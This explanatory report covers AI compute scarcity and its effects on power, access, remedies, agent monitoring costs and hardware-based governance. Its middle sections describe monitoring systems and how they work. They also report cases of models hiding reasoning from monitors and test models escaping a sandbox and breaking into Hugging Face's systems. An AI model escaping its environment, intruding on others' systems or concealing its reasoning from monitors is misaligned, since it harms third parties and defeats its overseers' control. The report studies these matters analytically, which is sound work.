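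Agents could not yet replace the people a coup requires. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was up from 23 percent in March, so this limit may not last. Another check is that the companies that own the data centres could shut off OpenAI's or Anthropic's chips. This check would fail if the owner joined the plot or a government ordered it not to interfere, and it would weaken as developers built their own data centres. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules, binding on a developer's leaders too, against using AI to seize power. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Sharing would be difficult in a shortage, because each body would need enough compute to make real use of the model.

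### Countries outside the leading group

Patel estimates that about 70 percent of new AI capacity, measured in watts, is in the United States and less than 10 percent in China. Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, argues that most other countries will lose timely access to the best models, because developers will restrict dangerous models to customers they trust and try to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. A shortage of compute makes this worse. Software companies have wanted every market they could get because selling one more licence costs almost nothing, but a new AI customer uses chips that another customer wants. A large population therefore gives a country less bargaining power than it used to. Leicht expects the US government, once it has a say in who gets a model, to use that access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

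Leicht argues that only last year's abilities are getting cheaper, while the newest models have become more expensive. Falling prices may therefore not solve the problem, as many people hope they will. How much this matters depends on what a country uses AI for. A hospital that summarises patient records loses little by using a model from six months ago, but a bank could lose a great deal if its attackers have a newer model than its defenders.

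Leicht wrote soon after the Mythos announcement, and later events have partly supported the argument. The US government controlled who regained access to Mythos 5, which fits the argument, but Anthropic also extended Mythos to organisations abroad and released Fable 5 to the public within about two months. Leicht had predicted that everyone would get such a model after a few months, but that many would not have enough tokens to use it well. Claude's Pro subscribers experienced something close to this.

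Leicht proposes, among other remedies, that US allies offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual right to use the best models. If a company broke the contract, the host country could cut off power to an expensive data centre. This would give a small country some leverage, as long as it could manage without the services the data centre provided to its own users. The US government could still forbid access, though Leicht expects companies with so much money at stake to lobby against it. The host would also need to secure the data centre well, because a developer will not put its model weights where somebody might steal them.

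### Why power may stay spread out

Chinese developers are the best evidence that a company can do well without a large share of the world's compute. Patel estimates that the leading ones, apart from ByteDance, each have at most 100 to 200 megawatts, or no more than 4 percent of what he expects Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. Yet he thinks their models are not that far behind. The price of older abilities also falls quickly. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites a 1,000-fold fall in three years, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens, for the same benchmark score. However, distillation may explain some of the catching up, and the developers whose models are being distilled could slow it by restricting access to them, as Leicht expects.

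Customers don't treat the cheap models as equivalent to the leading ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that leading models earn the vast majority of revenue from API access to models. Revenue understates how much the cheap models are used, since their tokens sell for so little. But buyers who choose a leading model when they could pay a tenth as much presumably get something of value for the extra money.

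Competition among the leaders gives customers more protection, and may be why Anthropic cut its token prices and kept Fable 5 in some subscriptions. Cloud companies have also begun to sell the same models as their rivals. Amazon used to offer Claude but not OpenAI's models and now sells both, and Microsoft has added Claude. A customer who dislikes one cloud company's terms can often get the same model from another, although the developer still decides which models any of them may sell.

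Paying customers also finance new capacity. A developer that earns $50 million from a megawatt costing $13 million has enough left to rent almost three more. If it stopped serving customers, it would have to raise that money from investors. Patel believes that customers such as Jane Street and Meta gain far more from AI than Anthropic earns by selling it to them, though his figures were guesses. He also acknowledged that this would no longer be reassuring if Anthropic could earn more by using the compute itself, and called the argument "my cope". Competition constrains what developers sell much more than what they keep for their own use, and may even push them to keep more if each fears that a rival will build the next model first.

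### What economic models say about access

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks whether owners of scarce resources still profit when AI makes other goods cheap. Song compares two kinds of compute shortage. In the first, compute is an ordinary input and people want only a fixed amount of what it produces. As the technology improves, the same chips do more, and in Song's simulation the income from owning them falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In the second, compute puts a hard limit on output and people still want more, so the owners' income rises from 446 units to 607 and does not fade. A person who owned an extra 10 percent of the compute would get about 3 percent more of the economy's other scarce goods.

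Cheaper tokens therefore don't remove the owners' advantage by themselves. The advantage disappears only when capacity stops limiting what people can do.

Song also compares a market to a system in which users bid points they cannot trade, much like the internal currencies of old computer centres. If everyone bids their points, each person gets a share of the scarce good equal to their share of the points. This produces the greatest total benefit only if the points match people's needs. Whether equal points or a market does better depends on whether the people with the greatest needs can also pay. Weitzman found something similar for prices and rations.

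These results depend on strong assumptions. Song assumes that sellers compete and cannot set prices, so the model leaves out the market power of two or three leading developers. It also treats ownership only as a source of income, although a developer can refuse to serve someone who is willing to pay. Song acknowledges both limits. The model is useful for studying when compute owners get richer, but it can't show how much control they would have.

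Litowitz and colleagues estimated access to inference from the electricity supply. If all the electricity US AI would use in 2028 under one high projection went to inference at 2024 efficiency, it could produce about 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. That is a novel a day, but one agent writing 35 tokens a second would use it up in less than two hours. The true capacity should be higher because the estimate leaves out data centres in other countries and any efficiency gains. But training will take some of the electricity, and the largest models use much more per token.

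### Comparing the remedies

Charging market prices is the only remedy that pays for itself. High prices give companies a reason to build more capacity and users a reason not to waste it, and no official has to judge whose work matters. But they also let a trading firm outbid a clinic, and they don't force a developer to sell. If Anthropic expects to gain $200 million from using a megawatt itself, it won't sell that megawatt to a customer who offers $100 million.

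A guaranteed minimum would protect people who can't pay. By Litowitz and colleagues' figures, giving everyone alive 5,000 tokens a day, enough for several long answers, would take about 2 percent of the capacity they project. That leaves ample room to guarantee ordinary chat but not agents, since even an equal division of all the capacity would give each person less than two hours of agent use a day. Song's model suggests that people would prefer cash, because they could spend it on AI or on something they need more. Giving out AI directly makes sense if the aim is for everybody to have some, or if providers might refuse poorer customers.

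Some advocates want to make AI access a right. Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* describes a position paper that predicts ever tighter limits and proposes a shared network that would store pieces of earlier processing close to users for reuse. The prediction assumes that each person makes 60 AI requests a second at peak, which is hard to imagine even for someone with several agents. The paper also estimates that reuse could cut the compute for common tasks about tenfold. Reuse would help most with questions that many people ask, and much less with an agent working on one company's private code.

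Public compute would give universities, small firms and public agencies machines that no developer could take away. At $10 to $15 million per megawatt, a government could spend $1 to $3 billion a year to rent as much compute as a leading Chinese developer has. At the rents of late 2026, it could cost several times more. Existing public machines are much smaller. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100, or about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI used that year. Public machines can run open models, but owning chips doesn't give a government the right to run Claude or GPT. During a shortage, government purchases also raise chip prices for everyone else until manufacturers catch up with demand.

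Giving priority to public-interest uses would mean reserving some capacity for work such as medicine, disaster response or repairing critical software. This would help most where the people who benefit from the work are not the ones who pay for it. Anthropic did something similar when it chose which organisations got access to Mythos partly by how many people an attack on them could harm. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, because a drug company and a hospital can both call their work medical research, and every applicant has reason to present its work as serving the public. A small reserve with narrow rules would be easier to defend than a ranking of all uses of AI.

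Non-discrimination rules would require a provider to offer its competitors the same terms as other customers. Without them, a provider could deny a rival compute and blame the shortage. After Google capped Meta's use of Gemini, outsiders could not rule this out. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* suggests that regulators or auditors may need proof that a provider's allocation matches its stated rules, but notes that the technical methods for producing it are not yet practical. The rules would also need a security exception, which a provider could abuse, because without one Anthropic could not have limited Mythos to vetted defenders.

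Extending these rules to a developer's own use would be the hardest part. The government once made IBM's service bureau pay the same prices as outsiders, but a developer that charges its researchers $2,400 a day for AI is only paying itself. A limit on quantity, such as reserving a share of capacity for customers, would have more effect. To enforce it, a regulator would have to know how the developer divides its chips each week and decide whether research that makes the models safer or cheaper to run counts against the limit.

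## What it costs to monitor AI agents when compute is short

A developer that divides its chips between customers and its own research also needs compute to check what its agents do. These checks bring in no revenue of their own and take capacity that could run more agents.

Developers usually monitor in stages, because checking everything thoroughly would take too much compute. A lightweight automatic check runs on all the traffic, a stronger model examines whatever it flags, and people review the few cases that remain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's own models. Small classifiers inspect a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for every token it writes. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases, using more compute the further a case goes.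 They check the agent's tool use, any written reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between detecting a problem and sending an alert, so an agent could run for an hour before anybody stops it. At 35 tokens a second, it would write about 126,000 tokens in that time, about the length of a novel.

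### Working out the overhead

Monitoring overhead is the extra compute spent on checking, as a share of the compute that does the work. For each kind of check, multiply the share of traffic it covers by its cost relative to the work, then add the results:

overhead = (share checked × relative cost) + (share checked × relative cost) + …

Suppose the lightweight check covers all traffic and uses 5 percent as much compute as the work itself. A stronger model then examines a twentieth of the traffic, using as much compute as the work it examines. Each step adds 5 percent, so monitoring raises the total compute needed by 10 percent. If the chips are already fully used, the developer can run only 1/1.1 as many copies, or about 9 percent fewer. A developer with room for 430,000 long-running agents would lose about 39,000 of them.

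Cutting the first check's compute use from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce the overhead to 6 percent. If the check still used 5 percent but flagged a tenth of the traffic instead of a twentieth, the overhead would rise to 15 percent. Most of the tasks it flags will be harmless. If one task in 10,000 is dangerous and the first check flags one in 20, the stronger model has to examine 500 tasks for each dangerous one, even if the first check catches every dangerous task.

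### Anthropic's classifiers

The best public measurements come from Anthropic's classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they add 23.7 percent to inference compute, assuming an efficient implementation with caching. That figure already reflects the savings from training the classifiers from a smaller Claude model. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

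A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that the overhead and refusals had made the system less practical to deploy. They first replaced its separate checks of the user's request and the model's answer with a single larger classifier that read the answer in the context of the request, which increased the compute needed. They then looked for ways to run that classifier less often.

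| Design | Cost relative to the earlier system | Traffic that gets a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | None |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150% | None |
| Small classifier first, larger one on what it flags | 27.8% | About 10% |
| Probe first, classifier added on what it flags | 3.5% | About 5.5% |

In the third design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one. Running the small classifier on all traffic took 0.33 units of compute, and running the larger one on a tenth of the traffic took 0.1, so the small classifier accounted for 77 percent of the total.

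The final design replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the second check accounts for nearly all of the compute that monitoring still requires.

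If the earlier system still added 23.7 percent, the final one adds about 0.8 percent. This conversion is rough because the systems protected different Claude models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run. In a month of production traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5 percent of exchanges for a second check, and the system refused 0.05 percent of all requests. More than 99 percent of the second checks therefore ended with the request going through. The design that used the least compute also held up best against the people Cunningham and colleagues recruited to attack it, so the savings did not come from weaker protection.

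### Why agents cost more to check

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, though the share varies widely by type of work. That is about 25 times the share for Anthropic's final classifiers, but the two systems detect different things. A dangerous chemistry answer can usually be recognised from the exchange itself, whereas a monitor may need hundreds of earlier steps to tell whether an agent copying a password file is doing its job or stealing.

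The compute needed for monitoring also depends on how often the monitor reads the conversation. For the 50-round coding agent described earlier, a monitor that reads it once processes 100,000 tokens, but only after the agent has finished. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every round processes about 2.5 million. It can avoid most of that by keeping its own key-value cache, but the cache takes up memory that another working agent could use.

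OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of the 20 percent. If its activation classifiers use as little compute as Anthropic's probe, nearly all of the 20 percent must go to the automated investigators. They might be examining a fifth of the work with as much compute as that work used, or a twentieth of it with four times as much. Outsiders can't tell whether the check is broad or narrow but deep.

The percentage also applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring. In the safety report published with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it also monitors all tool use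 by Astra when customers use the model, "with significant compute cost". If monitored work uses half of OpenAI's inference compute, the overhead on the total is 10 percent, and if it uses a quarter, the overhead is 5 percent. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share.

### Checks on a nearly full machine

Monitoring takes the same share of compute at busy and quiet times, but it delays users much more at busy times. The next table shows the average time a job spends in the system if the machine can complete 100 jobs an hour, checks arrive as additional jobs, and nobody leaves because of the wait. The times are calculated with the earlier queue formula.

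| Customers' jobs per hour | No checks | 5% overhead | 10% overhead | 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 60 minutes | Grows without limit |

At 50 jobs an hour, users would hardly notice even a 20 percent overhead. At 90 jobs an hour, a 5 percent overhead nearly doubles the wait, and a 20 percent overhead pushes the total work beyond the machine's capacity. To keep the wait at 6 minutes with a 10 percent overhead, the provider would have to cut customers' jobs from 90 to about 82 an hour. As before, these wait times don't carry over to AI chips, but the general warning that overhead causes longer delays when a machine is nearly full does.

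If the company doesn't charge for the checks, its prices won't lower demand and free up compute to run them. It has to tighten usage limits, take compute from its own researchers or let the service slow down.

It could also run some of the checks at night, as SUMEX's staff did with their routine work. This would work for finding slow patterns across many sessions, such as an account that keeps probing the same system. Night checks would be too late to stop a theft in progress, so the urgent checks have to run during the same busy hours as the agents.

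### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Much monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A monitor that reads this reasoning may find a plan to cheat before the agent carries it out. But generating the reasoning takes inference compute, so a developer short of compute has reason to want less reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, developed for Google DeepMind, of how useful a model's written reasoning is to a reader. Another language model scores each piece of reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same answer. The test can run on a sample, so it need not add much to everyday overhead. Several leading models scored well on hard benchmarks. The scores describe how a model reasons by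 default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that these scores do not replace tests of whether a model would deliberately hide something.

By September 2026, at least one leading model had become harder to monitor. The report on GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which the model runs through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. This takes less compute per prompt, but part of the reasoning never appears in words.

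The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI gave up readable reasoning to save compute. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives other reasons why the company can rely less on written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, they have become better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki doesn't mention recurrent depth there, but he does expect confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If it does, a design that saves compute on each answer could still be expensive, because the developer may have to hold the model back or pay for more elaborate checks.

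Further training may recover some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes three models whose reasoning had become a poor guide to what they did. Training them to write reasoning that carried more information about the output restored most or all of the lost monitorability. The paper lists compressing the reasoning, which developers do to save tokens, as one cause of the damage. The repair uses compute during training instead of during every later request, so it is attractive for a heavily used model. But the repaired model may also write longer reasoning, and each extra token has to be generated and checked.

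### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

Monitoring grows with the number of agents because every agent needs checking. Safety research isn't tied to demand in this way. It includes finding out why models misbehave, training them not to, and inventing better monitors. A developer can postpone all of this work without any customer noticing.

In July 2023, OpenAI tried to settle in advance how much compute safety research would get. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team that aimed to work out, within those four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team.

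Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after both leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

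Most sources told Kahn the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. On either account, publishing a percentage didn't secure the team's share, and the team had to compete for chips in the ordinary budget.

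The promise was also hard to enforce because nobody had defined how to measure it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most at the end. The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 compute would have been about 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three.

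OpenAI had some room to dispute the charge. In its announcement, it dedicated the compute to solving the problem and said that many teams would contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted towards the 20 percent. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. The reports are fairly good evidence that the team went short, but they can't show how much compute OpenAI devoted to alignment altogether, because the company never published an account.

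### Promises and proposals since

No leading developer appears to have made a binding promise since 2023 to reserve a share of its compute for safety. Rules based on computing power don't require this either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the main thresholds in the European Union, the United States and Britain, and found that all of them are based on training compute and leave out inference.

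Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company has not promised to maintain that figure. If research took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, the proportion Heim cited for the industry, safety work used 3.6 percent of the total. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute and how well they oversee their agents. It said it expected its own numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down.

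The figure of 6 percent of research compute can't be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent overhead, because the first is a share of research compute and the second is the overhead of monitoring particular work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job under headings such as research, customer inference, internal inference and monitoring. A separate heading for monitoring would be useful for any future pledge, because without it a developer could meet a "safety compute" target by counting checks it needed to run anyway, while cutting safety research.

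*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests a commitment to spend 25 percent of compute on safety once AI reaches 205 on an ability index where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety. The analogy is loose, but a commitment with a set trigger and percentage would at least be less vague than the 2023 promise.

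Whoever makes such a commitment has to take the compute from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that can take it from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers reduces service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but makes customers wait longer for better models. If those models would greatly improve service, customers lose less overall by giving up some service now. If the improvement would be small, the developer should cut capability research as well.

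In Gan's main case, using customers' compute for safety early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured, so the comparison between sources of compute is more useful than the percentages. Gan also finds that fixing a share in advance, before anyone knows how well safety research works, loses little unless the research also makes models more capable. That exception may be common in practice, since Pachocki writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to its progress on AI as a whole.

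### Whether a shortage weakens the checks

A shortage makes every check more expensive, because the developer gives up revenue as well as paying for the chips. By the earlier figures, a megawatt costs $13 million a year to rent and brings in $35 million in revenue when used to serve customers. If a developer serves customers with a gigawatt and checks add 10 percent to the compute each request needs, it can serve about 9 percent fewer requests and loses $3.2 billion a year in revenue. If chips were plentiful, it could rent another 100 megawatts for $1.3 billion a year instead. The financial incentive to check less is therefore about two and a half times as large when there are no more chips to rent.

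The Superalignment team's experience fits this reasoning, though it concerned research rather than monitoring. Cunningham and colleagues' remark about the first classifiers is more direct evidence, since it shows that an overhead of about a quarter was an obstacle to using them. OpenAI also focused its earlier monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and inference that used tools. It hasn't said whether cost was the reason.

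OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring in August 2026, during the shortage. The previous month, models that it was testing for hacking skills had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also moved safety research to its new secure machines ahead of other work. The newsletter thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who was encouraged that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though this slowed its own research.

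So an obvious danger can outweigh the cost of chips, at least for a while. No leading developer is publicly known to have switched off a monitor to free compute, although outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it. A company is more likely to leave a new kind of work unmonitored, or to raise the score at which its low-compute check flags a case, than to announce that it has stopped checking. Scarcity also gives developers more reason to reduce the compute that checks use. Anthropic's 40-fold saving on its whole-exchange classifier is worth far more when a company's machines are full than when it has idle chips.

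Scarcity does little to make full automatic checking more feasible, although one could argue that it helps because fewer copies run. The monitors run on the same limited supply of chips as the agents, so a developer with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the agents to check and a tenth of the compute to check them with. A 10 percent overhead is still 10 percent whether the developer runs 430,000 agents or 4.3 million, because checking each unit of work takes the same amount of compute. If anything, a large fleet has a slight advantage, because the developer can spread the cost of building and testing a monitor over more agents.

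Monitoring takes less compute relative to the work when the working model needs more compute per token and the monitor stays the same. A check that uses 5 percent as much compute as the work would use only 1.3 percent as much if each token of the work took 3.75 times the compute. But the monitor would then be weaker relative to the model it checks. Monitoring also takes less compute when a model reasons without writing, but only because the model leaves less text for the monitor to use as evidence.

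The argument is much stronger where people do the checking, because a shortage of chips does not reduce the number of reviewers. Suppose 430,000 agents run around the clock and each triggers one alert for staff every 1,000 hours, or 430 alerts an hour in total. If each alert takes one person half an hour, 215 people have to be on duty at a time, and covering all 168 hours of the week takes about 900 full-time staff. With a tenth as many agents, about 90 staff would be enough, or the same 900 could spend five hours on each alert.

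A person reading 250 words a minute needs about five hours to read an agent's whole 100,000-token conversation, and gets through only a tenth of it in half an hour. Reviewers on a large fleet therefore depend on the automated investigators to pick out the passages that matter, and may miss whatever the investigators missed. People are also busy with ordinary supervision. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed over six months needed at least one human intervention.

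A developer could hire more reviewers, but people who can judge whether an agent has breached a research cluster are also scarce, and many of them build the systems they would be monitoring. OpenAI's 30-minute rule offers some protection when reviewers are overloaded, because staff are supposed to stop the agent if they can't clear an alert in time. A shortage of reviewers would then cause more harmless work to be stopped and leave more chips idle until someone made a decision. The developer could avoid this by raising the threshold for alerts, so a shortage of reviewers could weaken monitoring even if there were plenty of compute.

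## Whether scarcity helps governments and outside evaluators

A developer that monitors its own agents also decides which alerts matter and what to tell outsiders. Governments and independent evaluators need a way to check for themselves, and the shortage of chips may give them one. If advanced AI can run only in a few large data centres, the owners know who their customers are and can cut them off.

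### Compute providers as points of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made an early case for governing AI through its hardware. A chip is a physical object whose owner can refuse to share it, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. A large cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide, and its operator can measure how much computation it does. TSMC made most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one company makes, so governments could track new chips from the factory.

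A month later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers help regulators by protecting models from theft, recording each customer's use, verifying customers' identities and some facts about their work, and refusing service to those who break the rules. Governments already use other businesses this way. Banks check their customers' identities and help stop illegal payments, and airlines keep passenger records and turn some people away.

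Providers already have much of the necessary information. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute each customer uses. Sastry and colleagues explain that network traffic also helps identify the type of work, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads files stored nearby. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could not yet confirm finer details, such as what data a customer had trained on, without seeing the customer's code and data. Providers also can't tell from chip-hours whether ten thousand agents are proving a theorem or attacking a bank.

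The argument depends mainly on concentration, which could outlast the shortage. But a shortage makes the threat of being cut off more serious, because a customer that loses its chips may not find others. It also makes providers more willing to refuse a suspicious customer, because they lose little when other buyers are waiting. A provider with idle machines would give up revenue by refusing. The owners who lost overseas customers to the US rule on remote access, for example, had to look for new ones while rents were falling.

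Cutting off a leading developer would be much harder. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so the owner, SpaceX, would have to empty a whole data centre and interrupt Claude for many people who had done nothing wrong. SpaceX also sells a competing model, so a government that asked it to police Anthropic would give it a closer look at Anthropic's work and a commercial reason to find violations.

### Why rules based on training miss inference

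Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶, along with a revenue test. None of these thresholds includes the compute used to run a model for customers.

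Ord explains how thresholds based on training compute can fail. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below every threshold, but with 10,000 times the usual inference it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference improves results about as much as 3 to 10 times the training compute. Over four tenfold steps, that compounds to between about 80 and 10,000 times the training compute, so Ord's factor of 1,000 is within the range. The gains often level off after a few such steps, though developers keep finding ways to delay this. A developer could also use 100,000 times the normal inference on just a handful of important tasks and run everything else as before.

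Ord would keep the thresholds, since the strongest models will probably still need a lot of training compute. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models that developers have trained further to reason at length. They could also test what a model can do with plenty of inference. The EU's AI Office can already single out a model for its abilities, and the Act's code of practice tells developers to take inference into account. Ord thinks California's law would not allow a switch from compute to abilities.

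A threshold on total inference would work badly because total inference measures the size of a business much better than the danger of its work. In Epoch AI's rack example, a short request takes about 10¹⁵ operations, so 10²⁵ operations are enough for roughly 9 billion requests. At the early-2026 estimate of 5 billion tokens a second, the whole industry would process that many requests in about five hours. Writing the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem would have taken roughly 10²² operations with a model the size of Kimi, or 10²⁴ if each token took 100 times the compute. A limit of 10²⁵ would therefore catch any popular chatbot and could easily miss the agents, even though reading their input would have added to their total.

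### What inference costs do to stolen and open models

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. Ord argues that stolen weights become less useful as more of a model's ability comes from inference, because the thief can't avoid the largest expense. Open-weight models also become less useful at scale, because their users have to pay for inference too. A shortage adds to the effect, since the thief also has to find chips.

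At late November 2026 rental prices, 1,000 B300 chips cost about $1.8 million for a week. In that time, the chips can complete 168,000 tasks if each takes one chip-hour, but only 1,680 if each needs 100 times as much inference, which is too few to run a large company's operations with stolen AI.

Spending $1.8 million on inference could be enough for somebody who needs only one good answer. Ord's exception is a person who wants very high performance on a few tasks, such as working out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling helps that person, because a weaker model that is easier to get may be good enough with more time to think. The customer would also be hard to spot, because Heim and colleagues designed their proposal for workloads that cost far more, tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. High inference costs therefore protect much better against mass use of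 a stolen model than against a single catastrophic use.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the inference stage on a four-level scale. The top rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The second means that the technology needs two or three years of integration work, the third that it needs perhaps five to ten years of research, and the lowest that the idea exists only in academic papers. Ansari relied on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

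Fifteen mechanisms got the best rating, including counting tokens, filtering outputs, restricting where a model runs and suspending customers. Of the others, two need integration work, two need research and one is speculative. The best rating means the technology is in use, not that a regulator could rely on it.

A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random, agreeing with Ansari on five and giving ratings one level more cautious on the other two. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53, or 0.74 when weighted to penalize small disagreements less. Ansari doesn't emphasize either number, and with only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would have changed both noticeably.

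Ansari then asked whom each mechanism could stop. The table shows how many of the twenty are adequate against a hostile user and how many against a hostile deployer, meaning an organisation that runs the model for itself or others.

| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | A state's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the mechanisms depend on an honest deployer. A state that runs a model on its own machines can turn off the filters and falsify the logs, so seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against it and the other three help only partly. The exact counts deserve limited weight. For example, one technique runs the model in a sealed part of the hardware that can prove which software it is running. Ansari rates this as adequate against a moderately resourced deployer but not against a weak one, which is hard to make sense of. But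 the drop from left to right is large, and a few corrections probably wouldn't remove it.

Of the mechanisms that already exist, account identity comes closest to the record keeping Heim and colleagues wanted. The provider links each request to a customer and keeps a log that an auditor could follow. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though it can approve a customer for no retention. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. If a break-in is discovered after four months, the requests behind it may already have been deleted. The identity checks are also weaker than a bank's, and an account in a reseller's name doesn't show who is using the model.

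A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can send each minute. In May 2026, Anthropic allowed its lowest tier of API customers 50 requests a minute and a much higher tier 4,000. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens per step at 35 tokens a second makes about two requests a minute, so the lower tier could run roughly 25 such agents at once and the higher tier 2,000, unless they reached the separate token limits first. A regulator with the right powers could order a provider to lower one customer's limit, which would shrink that customer's fleet of agents within minutes and require no new equipment. But a customer with 20 accounts would have a separate limit for each one, unless the provider noticed that the accounts were connected.

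Ansari considers rate limits partly effective even against a state, because a state would have to go through a commercial platform to run AI at commercial scale. This is true only while the state lacks enough chips of its own, so scarcity helps here until the state gets more.

Signed tool calls protect the record of what an agent did. The software that runs an agent is usually on the customer's side, so somebody could alter the conversation before it goes back to the provider, such as by inserting reasoning that the model never wrote. To detect this, Anthropic uses a secret key to generate a cryptographic signature for the model's reasoning, which stops matching if anyone changes the text. Google signs tool calls too, and at least one of its Gemini models rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

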